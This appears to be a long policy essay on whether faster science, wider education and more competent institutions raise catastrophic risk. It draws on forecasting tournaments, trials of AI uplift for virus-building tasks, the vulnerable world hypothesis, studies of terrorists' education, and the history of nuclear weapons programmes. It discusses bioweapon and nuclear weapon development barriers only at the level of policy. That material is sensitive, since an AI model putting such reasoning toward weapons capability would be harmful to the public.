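On Clancy's numbers, a 6% chance of adding 0.0229% to extinction risk adds about 0.0014% on average. The benefits of faster science are worth about ten days, so the added risk outweighs them if the future is worth more than roughly 2,000 years. This calculation leaves out the equally likely case where the experts are right, the danger depends on new discoveries, and faster science lowers the risk. If the risk fell as much in that case as it rises in the other, the two would cancel out. Clancy does not estimate the size of that reduction, so his odds do not settle the question for anyone who values the future at many thousands of years.

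He advises treating faster science and lower risk from new technology as separate goals, mostly without worrying about how they interact. He compares this to a climate policy that encourages economic growth while subsidising renewable energy. The advice suits a funder who cares mainly about people living in the next century better than it suits a longtermist.

### Whose forecasts to trust

Clancy's 75% confidence in the superforecasters rests partly on how well participants predicted each other's answers. Among superforecasters, the fifth who did this best put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, and the fifth who did it worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy infers that the people with lower estimates understood the opposing arguments better. But people with typical opinions may find it easier to guess what others think, and guessing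 opinions is a different skill from predicting pandemics.

Clancy also suspects that the experts are pessimistic in general. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance of a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%. The least worried third put it at 0.01%. Worry about AI should have little effect on estimates of natural risks, so at least one group was probably biased. Clancy thinks pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe, whereas forecasting tournaments penalise optimists and pessimists alike.

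There is a little direct evidence about how accurately experts predict biological attacks. In a 2014 study that Clancy cites, experts estimated how likely various groups were to use biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. Their low estimates added up to 1.2 attacks and their high estimates to 5.4, and one attack apparently took place.

The experts' answers in the tournament are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was zero bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, yet they gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, by then. Williams suggests that forecasters may not have tied their overall estimates to specific scenarios, or that the experts had other scenarios in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. Williams also cautions that the superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions,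 and that nobody knows whether they are as skilled at forecasting to the end of the century.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. However, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, and experts 24.6%.

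In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared more recent forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

These results concern AI rather than pathogens, but AI is one of the main reasons to expect that more people will be able to make dangerous pathogens. The results weaken Clancy's case for trusting the superforecasters, although they do not show that the biosecurity experts were right about extinction. AI systems may eventually provide another source of forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that these systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Nobody yet knows how well they do on conditional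 questions, such as how a change in the speed of science would affect the risk of a pandemic.

### Newer forecasts of AI-assisted attacks

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed a larger group of specialists for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, along with 22 top forecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The forecasters gave similar answers, so the two groups disagreed much less than in the tournament.

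Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Both groups again underestimated AI, this time on a question directly relevant to biological risk.

A laboratory trial then found the opposite kind of error. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests what AI can do in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks related to building a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025. In the internet group, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% of the AI group, a difference small enough to be chance.

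For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict these results. The median prediction for the AI group was 27%. Superforecasters came closest with 16%, while virologists predicted 40%, but the groups were too small to compare reliably. After learning the results, participants lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

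The danger from AI-assisted attacks depends on how quickly AI improves and how much it helps people in a laboratory. Experts have predicted the first more accurately and superforecasters the second, so neither group has earned trust on both. The trial tested only models from mid-2025. Participants said that if a later trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without it, they would raise their estimate of the yearly risk to 0.7%.

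None of these figures undermines Clancy's conclusion about ordinary deaths. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research organisation GovAI, considers AI that lets an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates make pathogens as complex as influenza and also helps them plan attacks. It estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, well below Clancy's break-even of about 10 million. But these estimates reveal little about extinction, which would probably require a far more dangerous pathogen than influenza.

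The newer forecasts support Clancy's suggestion that slowing biology may not delay the danger. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, better AI raised the estimated risk fivefold without any new discovery in biology. If AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% with targeted safeguards, namely strong protections on AI models and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen customers and orders.

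Faster AI progress also reduces the benefits of faster science in Clancy's model. He assumes a 2% yearly chance of a transformation, which gives the world about a 22% chance of staying on its present course for the 74 years that a discovery takes to reach the average person. If the yearly chance were 5%, that figure would drop to about 2%, and the expected benefits of today's science would fall by at least nine-tenths. The expected harm from bringing the danger forward would fall much less, because Clancy expects the danger to begin in about 15 years. On the experts' figures, faster science would then do more harm than good even if the future were worth far less than 95 years. This would not hold if today's discoveries kept making people healthier or richer after the transformation, a possibility the model leaves out.

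## Education, intelligence and the number of people able to do great harm

In Clancy's calculation, the spread of engineered pathogens begins on a certain date. The danger in the years that follow depends on how many people can make such weapons and how many of those people would use one. Better education and greater intelligence could raise the first number and might change the second.

In a 2008 paper on the perils of cognitive enhancement, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making people cleverer is dangerous unless they also become more moral. Cognitive enhancement means improving people's ability to think and learn. Persson and Savulescu were mainly concerned with drugs and genetic changes, but they thought that knowledge gained through ordinary education added to the danger too. The philosopher John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes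 their argument as five claims, which amount to the following:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, makes it increasingly possible for individuals or small groups to harm millions of people.
3. In a population as large as the world's, some people are bound to want to do this unless humanity becomes much more moral.
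4. Moral improvement on that scale is not possible now and probably will not be soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the harm until people find effective ways to improve moral character.

The second and third claims describe the danger. The first gives a reason to doubt that the good done by cleverer people will make up for it.

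### Whether harming is easier than helping

Persson and Savulescu gave the example of the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, where one man killed 32 people within minutes. They said that people can almost never save 32 lives that quickly. Harris called this absurd. He pointed out that in 2009 a passenger overpowered a man who was trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board, and that giving polio vaccine to 32 children takes little longer than the shooting did. He added that although vaccines took a long time to develop, semi-automatic handguns did too.

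Persson and Savulescu, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied that opportunities to do great harm are far more common than opportunities to do as much good. Any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but most drivers will never get the chance to save as many, because that requires a threat they can stop. The World Health Organization's programme to eradicate smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country. People who released the virus in major airports could start a global epidemic much sooner. Persson and Savulescu compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card.

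They are right about opportunities, but this does not show that making people more capable widens the gap between harm and protection. They point out that colonists spread smallpox just by handing out infected blankets, whereas protecting people required a vaccine and sophisticated medical research. If attackers need little knowledge and defenders need a lot, additional knowledge should help defenders more. It helps attackers more where a lack of knowledge is what holds them back, as it may be with engineered pathogens. The argument therefore depends more on the second claim than on the first.

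### Whether intelligence should wait for morality

Persson and Savulescu hoped to improve people morally, partly by using drugs or genetic changes to make them more altruistic and just. Elizabeth Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, pointed out that this would take major scientific advances, which cleverer scientists would probably make sooner. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argue that holding back cognitive enhancement would threaten the development of moral enhancement.

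Fenton also thought that Persson and Savulescu undervalued science. They had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 2% chance of a small gain and a 1% chance of losing everything. She replied that the gain is small only for people whose lives are already good, and that refusing to play is also risky, since humanity might need cleverer scientists to deal with climate change. Her second point matters more to a longtermist because, on Clancy's figures, even a small change in the chance of survival far outweighs ordinary benefits.

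Harris added that people would keep dying of preventable causes while everyone waited for moral enhancement. He also cited the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that one incompetent person could cause a disaster. Better judgement might stop such a person, whereas kinder motives would not. In Harris's view, education is the only proven way to make people more moral, so better schools would improve character as well as intelligence. His evidence is thin, because he attributes a dramatic decline in racism over the past century to education, public disapproval and new laws without separating their effects.

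Persson and Savulescu answered that they had called scientific progress worse in only one respect and had never proposed putting cognitive enhancement on hold. They wanted research on both cognitive and moral enhancement. However, they also went further than their 2008 paper, speculating that technological development became harmful overall about half a century earlier, when it gave people the means to end all worthwhile life on Earth, and that it will remain harmful until people can handle those means responsibly. They still wanted science to continue, because nobody can undo the invention of existing weapons.

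In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) give intelligence a larger protective role than in their earlier work. They accept that people rarely cause harm for its own sake, and now emphasise harm that people cause by mistake or as a side effect of pursuing their own interests. They say humanity may need cognitive enhancement to predict the consequences of its actions. Education is therefore part of the remedy if most of the danger comes from error, though the original worry is strongest where the danger comes from malice.

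### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Persson and Savulescu expected that perhaps millions of people would gain the power to destroy life on Earth this century. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), explains why that number matters. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

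- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems that require them to cooperate.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls these few people the "apocalyptic residual". He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no existential catastrophe happened. He leaves open whether it is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

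Nick Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Few people would want to destroy a city, but if billions could, hundreds probably would. The danger comes from people who are both able and willing to cause mass destruction. Bostrom calls the willing the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

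Even a weapon that is hard to make can threaten civilisation if it only has to be used once. Bostrom imagines a pathogen that could kill billions and that five semi-skilled people could produce in a year. He thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years after such a discovery unless governments became much better at preventing attacks. He also describes dangers that depend much less on how many individuals are able to do great harm, such as weapons that give an advantage to whichever government strikes first.

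### From ten thousand capable people to a million

Suppose that 10,000 people are able to cause a catastrophe and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying and succeeding in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

The table shows how this changes with the number of capable people. The last column shows the result if better character or better security halves each person's chance of trying and succeeding.

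| People able to cause a catastrophe | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Yearly chance if each person's chance halves |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 99.3% |

If the number of people able to do great harm rises from 10,000 to a million, the world faces as much risk in one year as it previously faced in a century, even if nobody becomes more violent and the weapon becomes no more destructive. Halving each person's chance of using the weapon roughly halves the total risk while the group is small, but makes almost no difference with ten million people, because at least one attack is still almost certain.

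Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about changing people's motives. When a dangerous technology is new, only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory might be able to use it, and screening applicants for those jobs could noticeably reduce the risk. Once average people can use it, he estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows in advance how destructive a new weapon will be, so devastating civilisation could take anywhere from one attacker to many thousands. He treats each tenfold step in this range as about equally likely. Halving the residual covers only about 0.3 of a step (the base-10 logarithm of 2), so if the range spans three to six steps, it prevents devastation in about 5% to 10% of cases.

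Moral enhancement would therefore have to reach almost everyone to protect a world where mass destruction was easy. Persson and Savulescu seem to accept this, since they argued in 2008 that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory.

The table assumes that people act independently and that newly capable people are as dangerous as the first 10,000. But a first attack might inspire imitators or lead governments to tighten security. People who become capable later may also be less skilled, and so less likely to succeed.

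### When education adds to the capable group

Education increases the number of people able to do great harm only where lack of skill is the obstacle. A few thousand extra graduates make little difference if a weapon requires a large government programme, or if it requires only glass, metal and a battery and people can build it without a degree.

People can understand how a weapon works without being able to build one. Far more people understand nuclear physics today than in 1945, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and probably no terrorist group has ever had one. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are still difficult and expensive to produce. Biological weapons may depend more on skill, because the materials are easier to get. But access to instructions isn't enough by itself, since few novices succeeded in the virus-building trial described earlier.

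The economist Robin Hanson questions whether the group able to do great harm is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his reply to Bostrom, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. This is a fair challenge to Persson and Savulescu's second claim, which describes a trend. It is a weaker reply to Bostrom, because his hypothesis requires only one sufficiently bad discovery, and data on past attacks would not reveal it.

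Educated people can also reduce the danger if enough of them work on protection. In the example above, suppose education made the capable group 10% larger. The yearly risk would stay the same if protective measures cut each person's chance of success by about 9%. A system that detects outbreaks sooner makes every biological attack less likely to succeed, so a small number of graduates working on such systems could offset a much larger number who only gained dangerous skills.

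### Education and political violence

Education might also change how willing people are to attack. After the attacks of September 2001, many politicians and academics recommended education as a remedy for terrorism. In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003), the economist Alan Krueger and the historian Jitka Malečková found little reason to expect that more schooling would reduce terrorism.

Their most detailed evidence compares the biographies of 129 Hezbollah fighters who died between 1982 and 1994 with a survey of about 120,000 Lebanese people of similar age. They knew the schooling of only 78 of the fighters, 47% of whom had attended secondary school or university, compared with 38% of the population. In their statistical model, a rise of 30 percentage points in secondary school attendance went with an 8% rise in participation in Hezbollah. The link became weaker and statistically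 insignificant when they accounted for where people lived, although a comparison limited to Beirut and mainly Shiite districts again gave 8%. The fighters who died may also not represent the whole organisation.

In a 2001 poll of 1,357 Palestinians, supporters of armed attacks on Israeli targets outnumbered opponents by 68 percentage points among people educated beyond secondary school and by 46 points among people who could not read. Krueger and Malečková also cite a study by the economist Claude Berrebi, who had educational information on 44 Palestinian suicide bombers and found that they were much more likely than other Palestinians to have finished high school and attended college.

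These comparisons do not show that education made anyone violent, because armed groups choose among volunteers. A Hamas leader told Nasra Hassan, a United Nations relief worker, that the organisation had far more young men asking for suicide missions than it could use. If such groups prefer educated recruits, their attackers will be better educated than average even if schooling has no effect on willingness to volunteer.

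In *Engineers of jihad*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog report that a disproportionate share of Islamist radicals have a background in engineering. In their early research, they listed 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world and determined the education of 284, of whom 69% had attended university. Of the 178 whose subject they could identify, 44% had studied engineering, compared with about 18% of male students in the same countries. Only 23 had studied medicine or science, the subjects most relevant to engineered pathogens.

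Technical education is not associated with extremism everywhere. Gambetta and Hertog found almost no engineers in left-wing extremist groups outside the Muslim world, where students of law, the humanities and social science were prominent. Engineers were not over-represented among Saudi militants either, and Saudi engineers had good job prospects. Among 265 Islamist extremists in Western countries, they could confirm university attendance for only 33. They attribute the pattern to frustrated career ambitions and a way of thinking that attracts some people to engineering and to strict, orderly ideologies. They found no evidence that the groups generally recruited engineers for their technical skills, and doubted that groups with more engineers were more destructive.

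Job prospects may also affect whether schooling leads to wider civil conflict. Krueger and Malečková report that the economist Joshua Angrist and others suggested that worsening prospects for educated Palestinians contributed to the uprising that began in 1987, though Angrist cautioned that the circumstances might have been unique. Across 543 German counties in the early 1990s, average education had no relationship with violence against foreigners. What schools teach and how governments treat dissent may matter as well. *'What Makes a Terrorist' and why the popular theories may be wrong*, a Christian Science Monitor review of a later book by Krueger, reports that he found a lack of civil liberties was the best predictor of terrorism and warned that expanding education without reforming its content might encourage terrorism.

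### From political violence to mass killing

Most of the people in these studies fought for political causes and did not want to kill as many people as possible. The Hezbollah fighters most often died attacking military posts, and only three died in suicide bombings. Nielsen cites a group with a more extreme aim, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to acquire weapons to kill nearly all humans. But such groups are rare, and samples of a few hundred militants are too small to show whether schooling makes an intention found in one person in a million more or less common.

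The results can still give a sense of scale. If Krueger and Malečková's 8% difference were entirely an effect of schooling and also applied to mass killers, the yearly risk from 10,000 capable people would rise from 1% to about 1.1%. If capable people were as over-represented among mass killers as engineers are among Islamist militants, the risk would be about 3.4%. If instead the number of capable people grew to a million, the risk would be 63%, even if no one became more willing to kill.

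The kind of education a donor funds matters a great deal. Primary and secondary schools give hardly anyone the ability to engineer a pathogen. Advanced laboratory training could, but it reaches few enough people that laboratories can screen applicants and supervise trainees. Screening and supervision would become much less effective if new tools let people do the same work without the training.

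## Competent institutions and weapons programmes

Most of the novices in the virus-building trial failed even with help from AI. Only governments have built nuclear weapons, using large teams of scientists and engineers, and some organised those teams far better than others. If poor organisation is what usually holds weapons projects back, a donor who helps institutions work better may remove an obstacle that has kept the number of nuclear powers small.

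### Why later bomb projects took longer

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans found that later nuclear weapons projects took longer and failed more often than early ones, even though people understood nuclear technology much better than they had in the 1940s. All seven projects that governments started before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten started between 1970 and 2010, only three had succeeded when he wrote. South Africa's took five years, Pakistan's 18 and North Korea's 29, an average of about 17. Iran's project was unfinished, and the other six had ended without a bomb.

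Inexperience does not explain the change, because most governments that started after 1970 had already run a research reactor for years, whereas the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain started when nuclear energy was a new field. Half-hearted leadership is also a weak explanation. France tested a bomb less than six years after a prime minister decided to build one, even though several of his successors tried to ignore the decision.

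Hymans thinks that many of the later projects were badly managed. In his reply to three reviewers of his book in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, by McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), he describes good management as giving scientists ample resources, letting them control their own work and winning their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Leaders who answer to strong institutions find it hard to interfere with this, but those who rule through personal loyalty can easily interfere and often do.

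Hymans compared the speed and success of each project with an index of its government's capacity. The correlation was −0.57 (he first printed 0.77 by mistake), which would mean that government capacity accounts for about a third of the variation between projects. He calls the index very crude and puts little weight on it. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, pointed out that the United States had the fastest project even though Britain, France, South Africa and Israel score higher on the index. The United States was fighting a world war at the time, which gave it an unusually strong reason to hurry.

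The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970, and governments that started weapons programmes later faced more obstacles from abroad, so the difference between seven years and 17 is a poor measure of what management contributes. Fuhrmann accepts that management matters but says the book's case studies do not show how much it matters compared with other factors.

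### China and Iraq

China's project is Hymans's main example of good management. It began in 1955 and produced a successful test in 1964. Mao Zedong wanted the bomb badly, and his interest brought the project both resources and political turmoil. According to a Carnegie Endowment review of Hymans's book (2013), the project's success owed much to Nie Rongzhen, a general and organisational "genius" who had the freedom to draw on his staff's patriotism and professional pride. Hymans says that Nie protected his scientists from the interference common elsewhere in Mao's government. China's submarine-launched missile programme had less protection and took nearly two decades.

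Iraq's project ran from 1982 until the Gulf War ended it in 1991. It lasted as long as China's but produced no bomb. The reviewer Gaurav Kampani blames much of this failure on Jafar Dhia Jafar, the scientist in charge, who insisted on his own approach to enriching uranium instead of a proven one and kept his teams from sharing information. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control in 1987, and Hymans thinks political interference then became suffocating.

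Kampani doubts that Iraq's political system caused its failure to build a nuclear bomb. Saddam mostly left the scientists alone until 1987, and they still achieved little. Iraq also lacked skilled staff and industry, and the same government successfully built ballistic missiles and chemical and biological weapons. China's scientists faced more political interference than Iraq's and still built a bomb. Hymans replied that institutions create strong tendencies but exceptional people can overcome them.

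It is also unclear how badly Iraq's project had failed. Kampani takes the book to show that Saddam never came close to a bomb, but the political scientist Nicholas Miller thinks Iraq was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the war began.

The comparison supports the view that competence speeds up hazardous projects. It is weaker evidence that broad improvements in government do so, because China's scientists had a manager who shielded them from the wider government. A general reform of the Chinese civil service might have achieved the same thing, but the case does not show this.

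### Skills that do not transfer easily

Organisation seems to matter at least as much for biological weapons. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists. She argues that developing these weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and that programmes rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend. In an earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she reports that even having the necessary information and experts did not guarantee a programme's success.

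Much of the difficulty is that people learn many laboratory skills by working beside someone who already has them, and written instructions are a poor substitute. In an interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley said that even people who know civilian biology thoroughly do not easily become experts in weapons. She also thinks that new tools, including AI, do not remove this barrier because they require new expertise. The novices' results support her view of AI, but that view may not hold for long, because AI already matches expert virologists at troubleshooting experiments, a skill that people have usually learned from colleagues.

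If she is right about the importance of teamwork, counting trained people overstates the danger from education. Ten thousand people might have the right degrees, but if a weapon takes a team of 20 who have worked together for years, very few groups could make one. Better management could increase the number of such groups even if nobody received more training.

Secrecy limits how much weapons projects can gain from better management. Kampani points out that political leaders usually lack the knowledge to judge their own scientists and rely on institutions to check the work. Juan Perón's government in Argentina, for example, fell for a major scientific fraud. A secret project has to operate outside most of these institutions. Open publication, outside audits and peer review help a vaccine laboratory find its mistakes, but a terrorist group that used them would risk exposure. Improving these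 checks should therefore help protective work more than secret weapons work. This argument is weaker for a large government, which can employ enough experts to check each other's work in secret.

### Civilian nuclear assistance

Civilian nuclear programmes are the closest thing to a test of whether peaceful capability leads to weapons. They train physicists and engineers, and power reactors produce plutonium as a by-product. Countries have received very different amounts of help with their civilian programmes, so researchers can compare what happened next.

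Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, to share civilian nuclear technology, materials or knowledge. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in them, especially if they also faced military threats. This was true even of help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann concludes that all forms of nuclear assistance carry this risk.

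*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) cites a similar finding from a 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow. The study examined technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. Countries that received aid related to producing or reprocessing nuclear fuel were more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

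Miller asked the narrower question of whether countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek weapons. He compared countries that had a power reactor running or under construction with those that did not.

| | With a nuclear energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that succeeded | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
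| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Yearly chance of US sanctions during a weapons programme | 29% | 8.9% |

The first row seems to support Fuhrmann, but it rests on about four weapons programmes in one group and 11 in the other. Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. After Miller accounted for this, countries with energy programmes had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could be due to chance. In seven of his nine statistical models, energy programmes were associated with slightly lower odds. So few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons that a moderate effect in either direction could easily go undetected.

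In the same calculation, industrial capacity had a much larger effect than nuclear energy. Countries with substantial steel and electricity industries had about seven times the odds of starting a weapons programme. If a country without such industries had a 0.1% chance of starting one each year, a similar country with them would have about a 0.7% chance. General capability therefore predicted the pursuit of nuclear weapons better than the closest civilian technology did. This is some of the most direct evidence for the worry about broad interventions, although it concerns heavy industry rather than schools or well-run ministries. Industrial countries may also differ from others in ways that Miller could not measure.

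### Why reactors rarely led to bombs

Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build. He thinks politics cancels out this advantage, because reactors give foreign intelligence agencies something to watch and a country that depends on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions.

In the late 1940s the Swedish government planned an energy programme that would also produce plutonium for weapons, but the programme ended up making a bomb harder to build. By the early 1960s its reactors used heavy water from the United States, and military use would have violated the spirit of the two countries' agreement. Swedish officials then found that American enriched uranium would be a cheaper fuel, but it came with inspections. In Taiwan, officials meeting in 1977 expected nuclear plants to supply half of the island's electricity before long. Most said Taiwan had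 to accept American demands because the United States controlled the fuel.

These pressures did not always work. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons while they had energy programmes. The United States did not threaten France with sanctions, and it waived those on India and Pakistan when other priorities seemed more important.

Selection may distort both Fuhrmann's and Miller's results, because countries do not acquire nuclear technology at random. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian help, which would make the help look more dangerous than it is. Governments that choose nuclear energy may have less interest in weapons or be easier to pressure, which would make reactors look safer than they are. Suppliers might also refuse to build reactors for the most worrying customers, but Miller found only one case, Libya, where such a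 refusal succeeded, and Libya had already started a weapons programme. He accounted for rivalries, alliances and recent military disputes, but accepts that unmeasured differences could remain.

The two studies also measure different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. These countries could gain knowledge without coming to depend on foreign fuel. Miller suggests this is why agreements might raise the risk when full energy programmes do not.

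Training scientists can weaken a weapons project. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Yugoslavia's President Tito ordered his country to build a bomb. Hymans argues that foreign contacts had by then helped many of Yugoslavia's best scientists move abroad. In his view, foreign help greatly benefits well-managed projects, but badly managed ones gain much less and may lose staff. In the roundtable, Fuhrmann said he struggled to think of another case like Yugoslavia's. Hymans cited supporting statistical work by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery.

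### Inspection and the eradication of smallpox

Miller argues that civilian nuclear energy has been fairly safe largely because people feared that it would not be. A 1946 American government report warned that atomic weapons and peaceful atomic energy needed the same industry. Governments later created the IAEA, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 1978, the United States began requiring countries to open all their nuclear sites to inspection before it would export nuclear goods to them, and the other main suppliers followed in 1992.

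Inspectors have been much less successful at finding what governments hide. A 1983 Central Intelligence Agency report found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq, partly because American analysts expected Iraq to start with a power reactor. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not declare its reactors to the IAEA until 1992. The agency's analysis then indicated that North Korea had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. In 1997 the IAEA approved a stronger model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more sites, but only in countries that accept it.

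Suppose that foreign governments have a 10% chance each year of discovering a secret weapons project in time to stop it. A project that takes 17 years, the average for Hymans's later successes, has about a 17% chance of finishing before it is discovered. One that takes seven years, the average for the earlier projects, has about a 48% chance. The annual chance of discovery would have to rise to almost 23% to bring that back down to 17%. If better institutions speed up weapons projects and their discovery by about the same proportion, the two effects roughly cancel out, so a broad improvement reduces the danger only if it helps the people looking for weapons more than the people building them.

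Smallpox eradication was a clearer success for protection, and it also depended on organisation. A vaccine had existed since 1796, but the disease was still killing perhaps two million people a year when the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign in 1967. Its teams vaccinated large populations, but they also searched for outbreaks, isolated patients and vaccinated the people around them. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977.

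Good organisation was not enough, since the same agency had tried to eradicate malaria and abandoned the attempt in 1969. Smallpox was easier to eradicate because it had no animal hosts, its symptoms were easy to recognise and one vaccination gave long protection.

The Soviet Union proposed the global campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1958 and donated large amounts of vaccine, yet its military also developed smallpox as a weapon. Eradication made such a weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped routine vaccination and most people now have no immunity. The campaign still saved many millions of lives, and a world with widespread smallpox would hardly be safer. But Soviet knowledge of smallpox served both the eradication campaign and the weapons programme, depending on what officials wanted.

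### Better decisions in the service of bad aims

80,000 Hours has recommended improving how important institutions make decisions as a way to reduce many risks at once. Typical proposals include training officials in forecasting and having them test policies before adopting them. One objection is that competence helps an institution pursue whatever aims it already has, so a defence ministry that forecasts better may choose better weapons.

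Supporters of this work can answer that hardly any officials want a global catastrophe. If most of the danger comes from error, as Persson and Savulescu now emphasise, officials who understand the consequences of their choices will do less harm even if their aims stay the same. Supporters can also choose whom to help, for example by working with health agencies instead of weapons laboratories.

This answer is convincing for accidents and oversights but less so for rivalry, where leaders may correctly conclude that a dangerous weapon would make their own country safer while making the world less safe. Clearer reasoning would not change that conclusion unless it also helped them reach agreements with their rivals.

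Hymans and Ouagrham-Gormley mostly studied one kind of competence, execution, which is the ability to finish difficult projects. Execution helped both the smallpox eradication campaign and China's bomb project, so there is no general reason to expect better execution to favour protection over weapons.

Accuracy appears somewhat more protective. Hymans argues that exaggerated estimates of what governments can build encourage disastrous wars, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But accuracy also helps weapons builders. Someone who judged enrichment methods better might have stopped Jafar from choosing the wrong one. Assessments can also protect without being very accurate. Miller's figures imply that American assessments were correct about 37% of the time for countries with energy programmes and 33% for countries without them. Analysts tended to overestimate the first group and underestimate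 the second, so suspicion may have done more than good judgement to discourage weapons programmes in countries with reactors.

The history of nuclear energy supports the value of foresight, because people who expected it to spread weapons built safeguards to prevent this. But they had a specific danger in mind, so their success is weak evidence that general training in forecasting would lead officials to prepare for dangers nobody has yet identified.

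Restraint probably did the most to limit the number of nuclear powers. Miller lists 28 countries that had nuclear energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued a bomb. In an earlier book, Hymans concluded that the main reason fewer than ten countries have one is that most leaders shy away from deciding to build it. None of these studies shows that better-run governments are more restrained. Hymans warns that advanced countries have always been the most capable of causing havoc. Michael Chase, another of his reviewers, infers that well-governed American allies such as Japan and South Korea could build a bomb fairly quickly if they chose to. Better institutions would make restraint more important, because fewer projects would fail through bad management.

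## How general progress feeds AI, and what capable AI does for attack and defence

Few countries have nuclear weapons, mostly because few governments chose to build them. That kind of restraint limits advanced AI much less, because companies build it to sell. General progress could help these companies by providing more investment, chips, electricity, trained people and scientific ideas.

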